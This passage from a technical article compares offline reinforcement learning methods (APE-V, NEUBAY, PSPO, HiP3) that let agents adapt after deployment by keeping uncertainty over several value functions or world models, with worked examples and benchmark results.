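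Memory could also help with the lamp whose wiring is reversed in the second building. If the robot starts by giving both wirings equal odds, the result of a single crossing shifts the odds to 19 to 1. The robot could soon follow the lamp in the first building and do the opposite in the second, and be right 95% of the time in both, compared with 90% if it always followed the blurred view. But the first building's logs contain no evidence of a reversed lamp, so a designer would have to include that possibility in the prior.

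### Several value functions and a running belief

A posterior over whole environments is usually too hard to compute. The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, APE-V, uses several Q-functions instead, each standing for one possible environment. A weight $b_k$ for each function represents the belief. The weights start out equal and change after every step:

$$b'_k \;\propto\; b_k \exp\Big(-\big[Q_k(s,b,a) - r - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\, Q_k(s',b,a')\big]^2\Big)$$

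The policy receives the weights as an extra input and maximises the weighted average of the Q-functions. Suppose there are two Q-functions, and at each step the first misses its target by 0.1 and the second by 1. The first then has 73% of the weight after one step and 95% after three.

The temporal-difference error is a rough substitute for the probability of the agent's observations. It compares a value function's estimate for one state with the reward plus the same function's discounted estimate for the next state, so a function can be badly wrong and still keep its weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, a function that overestimates every value by 10 has an error of only 0.1.

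In one experiment, the agent had 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, only one of which was unlocked. A photograph of an aeroplane, car, ship or truck indicated which one. An agent that misclassifies a new photograph and can't adapt will keep trying the wrong door until time runs out. When a door didn't open, APE-V tried another, and it had the highest success rate. It often succeeded even when only one of its five Q-functions had classified the photograph correctly.

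A cautious agent, which subtracted a penalty for disagreement between its Q-functions, did worse than an agent with a single Q-function. It tended to stop before trying any door. To see why, suppose one Q-function values the right-hand door at 1 and the upper door at 0, another does the reverse, and both value standing still at 0.4. Both doors average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so subtracting the standard deviation leaves each door worth 0. Standing still keeps its value of 0.4 because the functions agree on it, so it looks better than either door.

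The second experiment tested agents on Procgen mazes they had not seen in training. The dataset contained every position in the training mazes and a move in every direction, so it had no gaps for those mazes. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31% of new ones, compared with 23% for a cautious agent and 24% for a single Q-function. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79%, 75% and 75%. Caution made almost no difference, though data this complete left little to be cautious about. Adaptation added 4 to 8 percentage points, far less than the roughly 50 gained from training on more mazes.

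The improvement on D4RL was small. Ghosh and colleagues think this is because these datasets rarely leave the agent with several distinct possibilities to choose from. For these tests, they also built APE-V from Q-functions that were already pessimistic, each taking the lowest of several estimates, so the agent was still choosing among cautious value functions.

### Planning hundreds of steps ahead

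Ni and colleagues drop the penalty for uncertainty altogether. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, keeps its uncertainty in a set of world models:

1. It trains 100 world models on the dataset.
2. It picks one model at random and lets the policy act inside it, starting from a recorded history. The model stays the same for the whole imagined run.
3. It ends the run if the models disagree about a step more than they do anywhere in the dataset.
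4. It trains a policy and a Q-function, both with memory, on a mixture of recorded and imagined runs.

The second step gives the agent something to learn. If the new action's payoff in the ten-step example changed randomly at every step, the agent would learn nothing about the next payoff from trying the action, and every policy would earn 5 on average.

Without a penalty, overestimation returns. NEUBAY limits it by using long imagined runs, which postpone the point where the target relies on an estimated value:

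$$Q(h_t,a_t) \;\leftarrow\; \sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^j\, \hat{r}_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(h_{t+H},a_{t+H})$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $\hat{r}$ is an imagined reward. In the earlier calculation with a discount factor of 0.99, an upward bias of $e$ in every backup grew to $99e$. If each target first adds up 100 correct rewards, the accumulated bias $b$ satisfies $b = \gamma^{100}(b + e)$ and settles at about $0.58e$.

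But the imagined rewards have to be accurate, and errors in a world model also build up. Ni and colleagues therefore use layer normalisation, which rescales the features inside each model and limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a test on HalfCheetah, predictions without it diverged after about ten steps.

NEUBAY averaged 80 points on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, while the best cautious method averaged 84. The gap was wider on the nine datasets of NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data, where NEUBAY scored 65 and the best cautious method 73. On AntMaze it scored 29, while the best cautious method with a world model scored 65. However, NEUBAY set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 datasets that combined medium-quality behaviour with fairly broad coverage, but on only 3 of the 15 with narrow coverage.

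Ni and colleagues also changed one part of the algorithm at a time. The average scores in the table exclude two AntMaze datasets on which NEUBAY failed completely.

| Version | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | AntMaze (4 datasets) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEUBAY | 80 | 65 | 43 |
| Imagined runs end much sooner | 23 | 17 | 33 |
| Mild penalty for uncertainty | 80 | 60 | 3 |
| Strong penalty for uncertainty | 57 | 43 | 12 |
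| No memory | 76 | 67 | 1 |

The locomotion tasks require long runs but not memory. An agent without memory can't adapt to what it has seen, yet it scores only 4 points lower on D4RL and 2 points higher on NeoRL. NEUBAY's success on these tasks therefore seems to come mostly from better value estimates rather than from what it learns after deployment. Memory matters a great deal on AntMaze, where NEUBAY is still far behind competing methods.

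The averages also hide cases where caution helps. On the medium-quality Hopper data, the right penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54 to 106. Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by testing agents in the true environment, as their competitors did, so someone with only logged data might not get these results.

### Sampling world models only during training

In *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, Lin and colleagues also train on several world models. Their algorithm, PSPO, uses ten and gives each model $T$ the weight

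$$P(T) \;\propto\; \exp\big(-\beta\, F(T)\big)$$

where $F(T)$ is the average squared difference between the current Q-function and the Bellman target that model $T$ predicts. A model gains weight by agreeing with the agent's own value estimates, so it could also gain weight by sharing their mistakes. PSPO draws models according to these weights to produce imagined steps. It has no penalty for uncertainty, but a separate penalty keeps the policy near the behaviour policy.

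PSPO averaged 91 points on 18 D4RL locomotion datasets, 3 more than its closest rival and 10 more than DMG. It also did better than the other methods in a simulated currency sale, where the recorded trader had waited 80% of the time. Giving all ten models equal weight lowered the score by 68% on the medium Hopper data but by only 6% on the medium HalfCheetah data. Removing the penalty for leaving the behaviour policy lowered it by 79% on the expert Walker2d data. The method still depends on staying close to the recorded behaviour, although Lin and colleagues call it "pessimism-free".

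PSPO's updates provably converge if the world models are similar enough. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and both penalty strengths set to 1, only nearly identical models could meet this condition. In practice, the weights often favoured very few models. On three HalfCheetah datasets, the weights were equivalent to using one or two of the ten models.

PSPO keeps some uncertainty during training but can't resolve it afterwards, because the finished policy sees only the current state. In the ten-step example, it couldn't try the new action once and then use the result to decide what to do next. Its training objective also allows the model to change at every step, so the agent would gain nothing from finding out which model is right. *Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (2026), which extends the Bayesian approach to teams, uses the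 same sampled model throughout each imagined run, as NEUBAY does.

A world model can also keep learning after deployment. *Adapt for Planning, not Just Prediction* (2026) points out that the planner's choices determine which new data the model receives. If the model wrongly predicts that a route is blocked, the robot never takes the route, and the model never gets the data that would correct it. The paper proposes favouring optimistic models during these updates. In the ten-step example, an optimistic agent would assume that the new action gives a reward of 1, try it, and correct itself if necessary, which also yields 7.25 on average.

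### Can adaptation be left to online training?

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) generalise this line of work. They argue that if a policy will keep improving after deployment, offline training should prepare it to improve instead of looking for the best fixed policy. Such a policy needs memory, a tendency to explore and the ability to correct itself. It might adapt through memory alone, planning, temporary weight changes (as in test-time training) or longer online training.

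Ni, Jain and colleagues accept the objection that offline training should just provide a good starting point for online learning, but only where online experience is plentiful. Where it is scarce or expensive, they argue, a policy that gives useful actions almost no probability may take too long to rediscover them. They also argue that methods with some memory, such as the Decision Transformer, aren't adaptive enough, because training still ties them to the recorded behaviour.

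*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some support to this reply. It compares optimistic offline policies, which maximise predicted reward, with cautious ones, which avoid uncertain predictions. During further training, the cautious policies did better in the original task, while the optimistic ones did better when the researchers changed the physics and rewards. Its method, HiP3, therefore keeps a pool of both kinds. After deployment, HiP3 learns from rewards which policy to use in each state and continues to train the chosen one.

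The table gives average scores on 12 datasets after 100,000 online steps. MBPO, a method that learns a world model, started without offline data.

| Method | Offline training | Original task | Changed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiP3 | Yes | 89 | 77 |
| MBPO | No | 72 | 59 |
| Cal-QL | Yes | 66 | 44 |
| AWAC | Yes | 60 | 45 |
| PEX | Yes | 54 | 40 |

In the changed tasks, three methods with offline training did worse on average than MBPO, which trained from scratch. Their offline training may have made them too narrow, but MBPO also learns a world model and they don't, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. HiP3 isn't always better than other methods. On Walker2d data of medium and expert quality, it scored 79 in the original task, while Cal-QL scored 110. HiP3's performance also drops at the start of online training, when a deployed robot would already be working.

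### What finding out can cost

A second objection to the position paper is that caution should come first where mistakes are serious. Ni, Jain and colleagues limit their claim to policies that will keep improving, and accept that some caution may still be necessary. Ni and colleagues likewise recommend restoring penalties where safety is critical.

In the ten-step example, suppose the new action also causes damage worth $c$ if it turns out to be the bad one. Trying it once then earns $7.25 - c/2$ on average, so the known action is better if $c$ is more than 4.5. A Bayesian agent would account for this only if its models predicted the damage. For a patient in septic shock, a failed trial could be fatal, and a good average over many patients might not justify that risk.

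The agent's beliefs are also only as accurate as its approximation of the posterior. If all its models wrongly predict that a corridor is safe, the agent has no uncertainty about the corridor to resolve. Using more models can help, but it takes more computation. When Ni and colleagues reduced NEUBAY's world models from 100 to 5, its average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80 to 66. For one HalfCheetah dataset, training the 100 models took six hours on a single graphics processor, and training the agent took over four more.

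Few benchmarks measure whether an agent improves after deployment. Ni, Jain and colleagues propose adding up the returns from $K$ successive episodes in the same environment and averaging over a range of environments:

$$J_{\text{eval}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[G_1 + G_2 + \dots + G_K\big]$$

Here $G_k$ is the discounted return of episode $k$, and the agent may remember earlier episodes. If the ten-step task repeats with the same payoffs, an adaptive agent averages 7.25 in the first episode and 7.5 in each later one, while a fixed policy stays at 5. Scoring only the first episode would miss the later improvement. Adapting would also show no benefit in a test whose data left the agent nothing useful to find out, which Ghosh and colleagues suspect is the case for D4RL.
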